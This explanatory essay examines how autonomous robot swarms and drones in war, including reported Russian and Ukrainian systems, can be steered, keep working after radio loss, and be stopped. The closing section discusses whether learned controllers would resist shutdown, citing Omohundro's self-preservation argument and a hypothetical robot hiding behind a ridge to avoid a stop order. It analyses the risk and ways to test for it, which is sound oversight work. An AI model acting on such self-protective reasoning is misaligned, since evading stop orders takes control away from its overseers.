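The army could instead keep orders as ordinary values but protect certain leader robots so well that it can trust them. Usevitch and Panagou show that this reduces the minimum number of leaders from 2F + 1 to F + 1, where F is the number of faulty neighbours each robot must withstand. If F is three, the group would need four leaders instead of seven. In one of their simulations without trusted robots, an attacker took over three of seven leaders in a group of 30, and the healthy robots still followed the remaining four to the intended value. But each robot received values from 15 others, which is difficult to maintain by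 radio in broken terrain. Secure hardware also does not protect a leader from artillery, and it adds cost and weight.

Usevitch and Panagou warn that in networks that let leaders steer, an enemy who captures more robots than the engineers allowed for could also steer the group, if the captured robots are well placed. In the five-robot example with F = 1, two captured robots that report 8 metres per second would raise the others' speed from 4 to 5 in one step. The followers' software cannot distinguish them from two leaders that have been ordered to speed up.

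Finally, the operator could broadcast an order directly to every robot. This suits a shared order such as "all halt", which would then not depend on neighbours' reports or on the density of the robots' own network. Each robot would have to receive the operator's signal itself, which takes more transmitter power or a relay high enough to reach behind ridges. The valley officer has such a relay for only six hours a day, and an enemy can jam it. The broadcast also needs a digital signature so that the robots can reject false orders sent by an enemy.

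Signed orders seem the best default, with the operator sending them directly where possible and the robots relaying them otherwise. They let the group keep its protection against false values without treating its own operator's orders as faults. The remaining difficulty is getting the signed orders to the robots, which a dense network makes easier.

### What linear models leave out

All these models are linear, meaning that a robot's response is proportional to the differences it measures. Linearity makes exact proofs possible, but it puts no limit on a robot's speed. A robot 100 metres from its only neighbour would drive towards it at 100 metres per second. Real robots have a top speed, so an operator may be unable to reach a state that is reachable in the model.

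Controllability is also less useful in practice than it sounds, because it requires only that the robots reach the chosen values at some moment, not that they stay there. An operator with one leader at the end of the chain can bring the five robots to 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0 metres at noon, but the followers immediately start to average again. With a single leader, she can hold the robots in place only when all five values are equal. She would also need a computer to calculate the input, and an error in the assumed link strengths could make the robots miss their targets. The chain's advantage in fine control is therefore smaller than the number of leaders suggests.

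The basic model also treats the links as fixed. In a real group, an order to spread out can break links and a repair can create new ones, which changes the network that carries the next order. Later work on changing networks deals with part of this problem, but its guarantees still require the robots to stay well enough connected over time.

Engineers often apply linear models to more complicated systems by considering only small changes around a steady state. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does this for a line of evenly spaced vehicles travelling at a constant speed set by the lead vehicle. As that speed rose, the line became more responsive and more fragile. The finding is relevant to a convoy closing a small gap, but much less so to one that has just lost three vehicles to a mine, because that is not a small change.

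Robots cannot make many military decisions by averaging their proposals. If half the group proposes to guard the northern road and half the southern, averaging would send the robots to a field between the two. Groups settle such choices by other methods, such as auctions. Neither the Kirchhoff index nor the number of leaders measures how well an operator can steer those decisions.

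## What the robots do when the radio link is lost

A robot can't follow a signed order it doesn't receive. The officer in the valley knows she will lose contact at noon, when the relay aircraft leaves, but most operators lose their links without warning. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand what the robots will do without orders. The robots follow this lost-link rule until contact returns.

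### Why links fail in war

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, which favours a jammer near the target. Suppose an operator transmits with 10 watts to a drone flying towards a target 20 kilometres away, and the enemy has put a 1-watt jammer beside the target. If the antennas are alike and nothing blocks either signal, the drone receives the operator's signal ten times as strongly as the jammer's when it is halfway there. One kilometre from the target, it receives the jammer's signal 36 times as strongly as the operator's. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, when somebody has to decide whether to strike.

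Terrain has a similar effect. If the operator's antenna stands on a 10-metre mast on flat ground, a drone 20 kilometres away drops below the radio horizon at a height of about three metres. Trees or houses in between block the signal at greater heights. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break a drone's Starlink satellite connection, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg.

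By November 2025, jamming devices had become "ubiquitous" at the front in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). A pilot can avoid jamming by steering through an optical fibre that the drone unreels behind it. But Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, writes that the cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly. Guidance software is a much lighter alternative. The Decoder cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the American think tank where Bondar works, which found that automatic guidance in the last part of the flight raised small drones' hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. One company's guidance module cost $50 to $100,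 so an army short of pilots and drones has little reason not to use automatic guidance.

Once a drone can finish its mission without a radio link, the army also has a reason to leave the radio out. In July 2026, Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* described a version of the Russian Molniya attack drone that carried only a camera and a flight computer. Its operators had deliberately given up contact with it. The drone transmitted nothing, so most Ukrainian detectors, which listen for control signals, could not find it, and jammers had no link to block.

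### Returning, waiting and self-destruction

The most cautious lost-link rule sends the robot home. The operator chooses the place and perhaps the route in advance, so she knows roughly where the robot will be if the rule works. In August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unarmed robotic helicopter, over Maryland. They had programmed it to return to its launch point, but it flew towards Washington instead, according to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*. Officials readied F-16 fighters to intercept it, but the link returned after about half an hour and the Navy ordered the helicopter home. The magazine says it was by then "just miles shy of the White House", while newspapers at the time put it about 40 miles from the capital. The Navy acknowledged the incident.

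An enemy can also exploit a return rule that works. Anyone who jams the valley robots for long enough sends them home and opens the road without firing a shot. If the enemy can also fake satellite signals, a robot may return to the wrong place. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor in 2011 that Iran had captured an American reconnaissance drone this way, though American officials blamed a malfunction.

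A return rule can also cause a self-repairing group to lose one robot after another. Suppose the relay's signal never reaches the ground behind one ridge, and every robot is programmed to drive home after an hour without hearing from the operator. The robot behind the ridge leaves. Its neighbours stop receiving its heartbeats, and one of them moves over to cover the gap. An hour later that robot leaves too, and another replaces it. The group loses a robot every hour, although each has followed both rules and the enemy has done nothing. Engineers can prevent this by having neighbours relay the operator's signal, or by having a departing robot tell the others to leave its sector empty.

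Under a waiting rule, the robots stay where they are until contact returns. Pasika's drones already do this, circling while they wait for an operator to assign targets. A small drone can wait for perhaps a quarter of an hour before its battery runs out, so it needs a second rule for what to do next. A valley robot could wait for about four days on a full battery. The engineers also have to specify whether a waiting robot may shoot. If it may, the officer controls where the robots are but no longer controls whom they attack. If it may not, a jammer stops every robot in the valley from shooting and leaves them standing still, exposed to the enemy's artillery.

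Some drones choose between such rules by themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that compares the ground below with stored satellite images. When jammers block its satellite navigation, its software can either turn it back or keep it flying until it has crossed the jammed area. An operator who has lost contact may not know which it is doing.

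Self-destruction is the surest way to stop a robot from doing anything further and to keep the enemy from capturing it in working order, but it is also the easiest rule to exploit. If the valley robots blow themselves up after ten minutes without contact, an enemy can destroy all twenty by jamming the radio link for eleven. A robot may also be beside a house when it explodes. A milder version erases the software and locks the gun, though an enemy can still salvage the parts.

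If robots return home, hold fire or destroy themselves when they lose the radio link, people still decide whether the robots use force, but anyone with a good jammer can end the mission. Armies facing heavy jamming therefore prefer rules under which the attack continues.

### Finishing an attack that a human began

Many Ukrainian drones now have a function that Zhluktenko calls target lock. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the software finds that object again in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it. If the radio link then fails, the drone continues the attack. Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that the Ukrainian TFL-1 module guides a drone this way over the last 400 to 500 metres.

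Reuters reported a strike of this kind in November 2025. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and told Reuters that his unit could not have done it without the guidance system. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that jamming or some other disruption had cut the drone's link, and that a human had selected the target before the drone guided itself through the final stage. The account rests largely on the pilot's word, but such strikes were no longer unusual. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, reportedly intercepted by Russian forces, in which a drone loses its signal several times on the way to its target.

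Under this rule the operator chooses the object but cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. How much that matters depends on how long the drone still has to fly. At 25 metres per second, it covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, and a gunner cannot recall a shell in flight either. Over 20 kilometres the same drone would need more than 13 minutes, which is long enough for a crew to surrender or a bus to stop beside the tank. There is also a humanitarian argument for the software, because without guidance 80 or 90 per cent of drones missed and came down in places nobody had chosen.

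The locking software can also lose its target or confuse it with another object. Bondar reports that once the operator has locked on, the Molniya's basic guidance follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, without recognising what type of target it is. Smoke, or a second vehicle crossing in front of the first, could shift the attack to something the operator never marked. Russian forces use the drone widely, reportedly launching about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

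Ukraine's operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, left more to the software. Ukrainian forces used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases. According to Ukraine, some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when the software detected a target. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft. Nobody had to confirm each aircraft during the attack, but planners had already chosen the bases and the type of target, and few other things on an air base look like a bomber.

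### Letting the software choose

Under the last rule, the robot searches for a target itself. Russia reportedly began using such a weapon, the V2U attack drone, in early 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russian forces used it near Sumy and that it uses image recognition to identify and select targets, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Its Chinese-built computer uses a Jetson Orin, a processor that the American company Nvidia sells for civilian robots. McAuliffe writes that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that an operator would need. Bondar concludes from the recovered hardware and the drones' behaviour in combat that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. TechRadar noted in July 2026 that no one had yet independently confirmed the Ukrainian findings.

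A group of V2U drones can also repair itself without radio. The drones attack in an order set by their wing colours, and a drone that sees the one before it miss takes over the target. But according to The Straits Times, a drone that merely loses sight of the one before it may attack too early, and the drones behind it may follow. Smoke could therefore change which drone attacks which target, and no operator could correct it.

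On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, gives the Ukrainian evidence that the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas for an operator's link. One computer, which was unencrypted, held pictures of the terrain for navigation, as well as code that showed what kinds of object the software was trained to attack.

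Investigators believe that an operator had directed the drone to this petrol station and that the software then looked for propane tanks there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. The software's choice of target may therefore have had little to do with these three deaths. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building, or might have seen people nearby and broken off the attack, if willing to do so. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her report three months earlier had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but those may have been injuries rather than deaths.

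The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut came earlier, in about mid-2024, and the evidence for it is thinner. It became public in June 2026, when New Scientist interviewed Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that his drones had gone to the front in a "Terminator Mode" without video or any other connection. He told the magazine that "everything it sees will be killed" (quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*) and that his company had not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones were used near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports at least two deaths. Kyiv has not confirmed any of this. The claim comes from a man who sells drones, and by his account they sent back no video that could show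 what they did.

In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had also used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it. No deaths from those attacks were publicly known by late August.

A weapon that searches for targets is hard to jam but may be easy to deceive. An enemy can build dummy tanks, or change how real ones look from above. The unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia made this easier, because the Ukrainians learned from it what to imitate or disguise. An army that wants to avoid such a leak has to encrypt or erase the memory, which makes it harder for investigators to find out why the drone attacked.

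### Whether fully autonomous drones have arrived

Writers on this war seem to disagree about how autonomous its weapons are. Stepanenko (2025) titled her work *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ten months later, Bondar wrote that the war had revealed "the emergence of fully autonomous weapons systems". A Ukrainian expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 still thought it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, since an operator can first guide the drone to the right area even if it then searches alone. These views differ partly because they date from different times. The other differences are over how much a human may decide beforehand if a weapon is to count as fully autonomous, what the wreckage proves and how many drones are involved.

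The Zaporizhzhia strike is a good test of the first point. Meduza and McAuliffe agree on what happened, but Meduza's headline calls the drone fully autonomous, while McAuliffe describes a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" because people had picked the petrol station. On the Ukrainian account, the drone was an autonomous weapon because nobody picked the tank it was to hit. Someone who regards the whole petrol station as the target will say that a human chose the target.

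A missing antenna in the wreckage shows that nobody steered the drone after launch, but it doesn't show that the drone chose its target. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already compared camera images with stored pictures on their way to a fixed point, without selecting a target. The code with its list of object types is much better evidence, but it came from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. There is no code from Bakhmut, and McAuliffe notes that reports of pre-programming raise doubts about whether those drones selected their targets.

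McAuliffe claims that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, which does not rule out that a few have flown. She thinks that drones with any autonomous functions are a small share of the millions used so far. The share may be growing. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports that in October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of autonomous Molniya-type drones near Zaporizhzhia every day.

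Russia appears to have used weapons that choose targets within an area set by people. Ukraine has probably done so too, on a small scale. Neither appears to have shown a large group of these weapons reorganising itself in combat. Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised something close to this, a group of up to ten drones that would redistribute tasks, pass on leadership and replace one another with little outside contact. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded it, and the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS asked had not seen it.

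### Control before launch and control during the mission

A person who sends out a drone without a radio can still limit the area it searches, the hours in which it may attack and the types of object it looks for. These limits direct the drone and help her foresee what it will do. Control during the mission would also let her act on new information. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian defence ministry rules require humans to verify targets in the final stages of an attack, a requirement that Fedorov's Crimean drone would seem to break. Russian officials, by contrast, define human control as the ability to alter a system, deactivate it or limit what it may attack, and if a drone has no receiver, only the limits set before launch remain.

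Limits set in advance can provide nearly all the control needed when the target is distinctive, the area is small and the flight is short, as with bombers parked on an air base. They provide less when the operator may wrongly predict what the robots will encounter. Suppose the valley robots' software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one. On a normal night ten civilian vehicles pass, so the officer can expect a mistaken attack about once in twenty nights. If a nearby town empties and 400 cars come through, she should expect two that night, even though the area, hours and permitted targets haven't changed. An officer with a video link would see the headlights and order the robots to hold fire.

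The limits also depend on the machine's own measurements. UNN's expert says an error could turn a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself into a threat to civilians or friendly troops. If the drone's position estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, it will arrive 4 kilometres off and apply its permitted area to the wrong ground. It can correct the drift by matching its camera picture against stored images, unless snow or haze hides the landmarks.

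Losses and repairs may also change the group after the officer has set its limits. Suppose she allows the twenty valley robots a total of 40 shots. If the group shares this allowance, ten survivors may fire all 40, twice as many each as she intended. If jamming cuts communication between two halves of the group, each half may treat the other as destroyed and fire 40 shots, for a total of 80. She can avoid this by giving each robot its own limit of two shots. The total then cannot exceed 40, and it falls as robots are lost, unless a repair installs a spare computer that restarts the robot's count at zero.

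Such separate limits still work well after damage, but they only cap what the robots do. They cannot ensure that the remaining shots go where the officer would have wanted, and she may not be able to find out afterwards where they went. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave neither operator logs nor video. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only the inputs from before the launch matter in deciding who is liable. Robots in a group could store copies of one another's records, so that losing one robot would not destroy all of its records. But they would have to transmit to do this, and the newest drones are hard to find partly because they keep radio silence.

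The officer can also make her permission depend on the state of the group. She might allow the robots to fire only while at least twelve of the original twenty are exchanging messages. If the group split in two, both halves could then never fire at the same time, and her permission would lapse once the group was very different from the one she sent out. However, an enemy could stop the robots from firing by destroying nine of them or jamming the links between them, and a commander who needs the valley closed will ask for a number lower than twelve.

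## How a robot group can be stopped

In the ambulance case, every robot in the valley stopped firing within seconds of the officer's order. For that to happen, she had to notice that something was wrong, decide to stop the group and send the order. Each robot then had to receive the order, check that it was genuine, obey it and stay stopped. A failure at any of these steps could have left a robot firing. Limits set before launch, such as a maximum number of shots, work without these steps, but they can't respond to an ambulance.

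### From noticing the fault to staying stopped

Verbruggen cites roboticists who think it may be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm starts to act in a dangerous or unexpected way. One reason is that operators may not notice the problem in time. They often judge a swarm by its physical appearance, which doesn't always show how well it is performing. When robots decide something by consensus, people can't easily follow the exchange as it happens, so they may learn what the group has agreed only when it acts. Live data from every robot would help, but it takes a lot of bandwidth. Reports collected through a leader robot use less bandwidth but arrive later.

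She then has to decide whether what she sees justifies opening the valley. The shot that hit the ambulance might have come from the enemy. Checking a second camera could save the mission, but the robots may fire again while she checks. An army can shorten this step by ruling beforehand that she may stop the group on suspicion, without punishment if she is wrong. The decision is harder because she is forty kilometres away and sees only what reaches her screen. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx gun raise fewer concerns partly because the user is next to the weapon, sees the surroundings change and can deactivate it if necessary.

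Sending a stop order requires a working console and someone on duty, and a single shell hitting the command post can destroy the console and kill the operator. A second console elsewhere provides a backup but also gives the enemy another one to capture. The robots also have to verify the order's signature. Since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken attack, an army might let several people sign an order to stop but only the officer in charge sign an order to resume.

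A robot may receive a genuine stop order and not carry it out because the part that should do so has failed. If the gun's control software has frozen with the trigger signal on, sending it another message won't stop the gun. Software that acts to avoid being stopped would be a further problem. Engineers also have to define what stopping means for each machine. A ground robot can lock its gun and stand still, but a drone that switches off its motors falls on whatever is below, so its stop order has to include somewhere to land.

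Finally, the robot has to stay stopped. If it keeps the stop order only in working memory, a restart erases it. The robot then loads its mission from storage and goes back to guarding the road. Engineers can prevent this by writing the order to permanent storage and having the robot check for it before unlocking the gun, but a repair that replaces the storage also removes the order.

### The chance that every robot receives the order

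According to research that Verbruggen cites, in most situations nobody can count on communicating with every member of a swarm. Suppose the officer broadcasts a stop order once and each robot has a 0.9 chance of receiving it. The chance that all twenty receive it is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, and on average two robots miss it. If she broadcasts it three times and every loss is independent, the chance that a given robot misses all three is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. The chance that all twenty receive the order at least once rises to 0.999^20, or about 98 per cent.

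The second figure is too optimistic for a battlefield. Random radio noise may cause roughly independent losses, but terrain and jamming don't. A robot behind a ridge that misses the first broadcast will probably miss the next two as well. If every loss happened this way, three broadcasts in quick succession would reach all twenty robots no more often than one. A powerful jammer links the losses of different robots, because it blocks the whole valley at once. If it blocks the valley a tenth of the time, all twenty robots miss the order during that tenth and all receive it otherwise.

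| Cause of the losses | All twenty receive one broadcast | All twenty receive at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 12% | 98% |
| Each robot has a 10% chance of being behind a ridge throughout | 12% | 12% |
| A jammer blocks the whole valley throughout, one time in ten | 90% | 90% |

Each robot's chance of receiving a single broadcast is 0.9 in every row, so the officer couldn't learn which row applied to her from a test that measured only this. The test might also overestimate that chance, because an enemy is most likely to jam during an attack, when the robots are firing most and she is most likely to need to stop them. Sending the order by another route, such as a different frequency or through neighbouring robots, is therefore more useful than repeating it, because the same ridge or jammer is less likely to block both routes.

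The officer also has to find out which robots have stopped. If each robot replies to the order and each reply also has a 0.9 chance of arriving, she hears from about sixteen of the twenty after one broadcast. Of the other four, about two have stopped and two are still active. She can't tell from a robot's silence whether it has stopped, is still active or has been destroyed.

Stopping the group is easier than solving the two generals problem, because a robot can safely stop without knowing whether the others have. But the officer still cannot be sure that all the robots have stopped, which matters when medics ask her whether they can approach the ambulance.

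### Permission that runs out

Engineers can design the robots to attack only while they have an officer's permission, which expires unless the officer renews it. The robots then stop attacking if a renewal message is lost or the command post is destroyed, and the officer can also stop them by not renewing permission. Robots designed to attack until ordered to stop would keep attacking if any failure kept the order from reaching their weapons.

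Suppose permission lasts ten minutes and the console sends a renewal every two minutes. A robot stops by mistake only if it misses five renewals in a row. If one renewal in ten is lost at random, this happens to one of the twenty robots on about one morning in thirty, which an army could probably accept. But an enemy who jams the link for ten minutes stops all twenty. If permission lasts two hours, the enemy has to jam the link for two hours, but the robots can also go on attacking for up to two hours after the officer loses contact. Renewed permission is safer for her and for anyone the robots might attack by mistake, but making it last longer to resist jamming also delays her stop.

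An army could instead give permission until a fixed time, say two in the afternoon. Jamming couldn't end the permission early, but an officer could do so only if a stop order got through. As another compromise, permission could narrow in steps. After ten minutes without a renewal, the robots might still be allowed to return fire but not to attack trucks that hadn't fired. They would be less exposed than robots that had stopped completely, but trucks that held their fire could drive through, and the software would have to recognise who had fired.

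It also matters who renews the permission. If the console renews it automatically, a renewal shows only that the console is switched on. If the officer has to press a button every ten minutes, she presses it 36 times in a six-hour morning and may start pressing it without looking at the screen.

American policy is moving somewhat towards weapons that people can switch on and off. The US Department of War's interim landmine policy (2025) lets the armed forces acquire "area denial systems" that someone can activate remotely when a threat is imminent or probable and deactivate when it subsides. The department, then called the Department of Defense, had already allowed such systems in 2020. The interim policy doesn't specify whether a system that loses contact while active should switch itself off.

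### When the group repairs what the officer stopped

Suppose that after the attack on the ambulance, the officer orders only robot 12 to stop. It shuts down and sends no more heartbeats. Three minutes later its neighbours treat it as lost, and robot 11 moves over to cover its sector. Robot 5 then sends robot 11 the same kind of mistaken sighting that led robot 12 to fire. Because the group has repaired the gap, the attacks may continue. A neighbour might also take robot 12's gun or send it a restart command, a standard remedy for a frozen computer.

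Ordering the whole group to stop can make things worse if only some of the robots receive the order. If eighteen stop and two don't, the two no longer receive messages from the others. If their rule is to cover whatever the missing robots were watching, they divide the entire valley between them. The army would want the same behavior from two robots that survived an artillery attack. A rule that robots may fire only while at least twelve are exchanging messages would stop the two from firing in either case.

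Engineers can reduce the problem by giving robots a separate "ordered to stop" status. A stopped robot then keeps its radio on and repeats the signed order in its heartbeat messages. Its neighbours record it as stopped rather than failed, so they don't restart it, take its parts or move into its sector. If the order applies to the whole group, they stop too and pass it on. Engineers can also give a stop order priority over every earlier instruction, so that when a robot with the order exchanges messages with one without it, both end up stopped.

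An order passed from robot to robot still can't reach a part of the group that has lost contact with the rest. The stopped robot's neighbours also have to keep the order in memory after its battery runs out, or they will treat it as failed a few days later. And the officer has to specify whether to stop a robot or a task. "Stop robot 12" lets another robot take over the sector unless the software forbids it. "Nobody fires in this sector" also applies to the replacement, but still allows robot 5 to send mistaken sightings to robots elsewhere.

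A separate stop circuit could disable a robot's gun even if the robot's software froze, and prevent the gun from being reactivated without human approval. The circuit would have its own receiver and battery, and would cut the firing current when it received a stop order. Only a person with a physical key could restore the current, so neither the robot's main computer nor another robot could undo the stop. The circuit would have to be built into the gun, because if it were in the robot's body, another robot could take the gun and fire it. Jamming could still block the stop order, but the gun would stop working anyway if the circuit also cut the current when permission to fire ran out.

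If no machine can reset the circuit, every false stop lasts until a person arrives. The US Army had a similar problem with its Spider munitions, whose control units permanently disable themselves if someone tampers with them. In a test in May 2010, 22 of 43 new units did this although nobody had tampered with them, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The office blamed the complexity of the software and safety features, and recommended considering software changes to prevent such shutdowns while soldiers were laying or collecting the munitions. That seems reasonable, but an army that keeps losing new units to a safety feature may be tempted to weaken it further.

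Limits on ammunition and energy can stop robots without an order. A robot with two cartridges can fire only twice, whatever its software calculates, and a robot with a flat battery can't fire a gun that needs electric current. These limits take effect slowly, since a valley robot that stands still can run for about four days. Repair can also defeat them. In a group of twenty robots with two cartridges each, two that miss the stop order could collect the ammunition from the other eighteen and have twenty cartridges each. Engineers could prevent this by fitting magazines and batteries that only people can remove, but the group would then lose some of the benefit of swapping parts.

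### Landmines that stop by themselves

Armies have long used landmines, and a traditional landmine can't receive a stop order. It stays dangerous until it breaks down or someone clears it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that in 2025 antipersonnel mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, most of them civilians.

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, contains the main rules on how mines must stop working by themselves. It came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties. Manufacturers must design antipersonnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up called self-deactivation, which disables it when an essential component, such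 as a battery, permanently runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one in a thousand activated mines working after 120 days.

Hand-laid antipersonnel mines must meet the same standard unless soldiers mark, fence and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving it. The protocol therefore allows soldiers at the site to replace an automatic stop. Its rule for antivehicle mines is weaker. Those delivered by aircraft or artillery need self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no limit on how often these mechanisms may fail. A self-healing field of antitank mines would come under this rule if an army delivered it that way.

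Under the protocol, self-deactivation relies on the mine's battery staying flat, so a robot could undo it by bringing the mine a new battery. The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with the mine, can still work after the mine has deactivated. By the same reasoning, a robot that has stopped should no longer defend itself, or it will endanger the people who come to collect it.

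The American interim policy is stricter than the protocol in some respects. It requires all activated mines, including hand-laid and antivehicle mines, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up. In published answers to questions about its 2020 policy, the Department of War put the chance of an American mine still being active after its set period at 6 in a million. The protocol's limit of one in a thousand is more than 160 times as high.

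The 1991 Gulf War gives some reason for caution. The GAO, which audits the government for the US Congress, counted 117,634 self-destructing American mines used in that war. At a rate of 6 in a million, fewer than one would have remained active. Engineers nevertheless had to clear Gator mines that had failed to explode, and *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, from the American watchdog group POGO, cites the GAO as finding more duds than expected. The Department of Defense objected that the GAO's draft contained factual errors and speculation. The duds don't necessarily contradict the rate of 6 in a million, because a mine that fails to explode may have a flat battery and be inactive. But an engineer can't see this from the outside and has to treat the mine as live, just as the valley officer has to treat a silent robot as active.

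Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran and former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had said privately that they would never use scatterable mines where their own troops were operating, even mines designed to self-destruct. They weren't prepared to risk soldiers' lives on the self-destruct mechanism working.

Self-destruction can also be dangerous when it works. In March 2026, images appeared to show American antivehicle mines near villages in Iran. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that the mines' self-destruct setting could make them explode even if no vehicle triggered them. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had used the mines, what precautions it took against munitions that fail, and whether it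 had warned civilians.

### How Spider lost its override

The US Army originally designed its Spider munition with a "battlefield override", as Human Rights Watch calls it, which let a person touching a tripwire set off the munition directly. The Army later dropped this feature. Now, when someone touches a tripwire, the operator receives an alert and decides whether to fire.

By 2009 the Army had removed the override, despite the service chiefs' earlier objections. That year DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* concluded that the loss of autonomous attack, together with the system's complexity, reduced a unit's "ability to control and fight a munition field". Control here means using the munitions to dominate the ground, which became harder when people were given more control over each shot. The Army had already begun a two-year programme to make up for the loss, and in 2009 it sent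 66 partial systems to combat brigades.

The test of May 2010 suggests that Spider could do its job without the override. Soldiers laid the munitions on time, maintained them and achieved the intended effect against a simulated enemy in 15 of 16 missions. DOT&E judged the system effective if its operators communicated efficiently with their observers and had clear rules about when to fire. An operator needs the same conditions to notice a mistake and decide to stop. DOT&E still considered Spider too difficult to sustain in the field. A platoon with a field of twenty control units and a radio relay could use up to 86 disposable batteries in 60 hours. In 2019 DOT&E still described an operator as controlling all the munitions in a field.

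Spider is therefore an extreme case of permission that runs out, because every shot needs new permission. If an enemy jams the link, the operator can't fire, but nobody has to send a stop order either. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) points out that Spider differs from a landmine only as long as a human stays in the loop and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards. Both conditions are easier to meet with Spider than in the valley, because Spider's munitions stay where soldiers put them and the operator can fire them from up to four kilometres away, whereas the valley robots move about and their officer is forty kilometres away. Under Spider's rule, the robots could not fire between noon and six the next morning.

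## Whether learned controllers would resist being stopped

If a robot keeps firing after an officer orders it to stop, a ridge may have blocked the order, or the gun's software may have frozen. The problem is different if the robot drove behind the ridge to avoid receiving the order. If the army then adds a second relay aircraft to reach it, the robot may move to deeper cover.

The officer can't tell from her map whether a robot drove behind a ridge because the ridge blocks radio signals or because it hides the robot from the enemy. Engineers can test this in a simulator by running the same scene again with a ridge that lets radio signals through. If the robot no longer goes there, the blocked signal was part of the reason.

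Software written by hand avoids stop orders only if somebody has written rules that lead to this, on purpose or by mistake. Learned controllers, which are decision software whose behaviour comes from training, are harder to judge. In training, engineers let the controller try many actions, score the results and strengthen whatever scored well. They choose the scoring but don't write the resulting behaviour.

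### The argument for self-protection

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the reasoning. A robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so one that values only chess will give a very low rating to any action that lets people switch it off, even if it has no fear of death or built-in survival instinct.

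The argument assumes the machine chooses actions by comparing how well they are likely to serve a goal. The target-lock software on Ukrainian drones doesn't compare plans.

A learned controller would have reason to resist being stopped only if being switched off also made its goal harder to reach. That is the case in most military missions, including keeping the valley closed, unless the stop order comes after the work is done.

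The machine must then have some action that makes a switch-off less likely, and its software must be able to predict that effect. Chess programs play better than any human, but they never interfere with the power button because they can choose and predict only moves on the board. Nothing investigators have published about the Russian V2U suggests that its image-recognition software models itself, an operator or a stop order. Nobody can stop a Molniya drone that carries no radio, but that is because people built it without a receiver.

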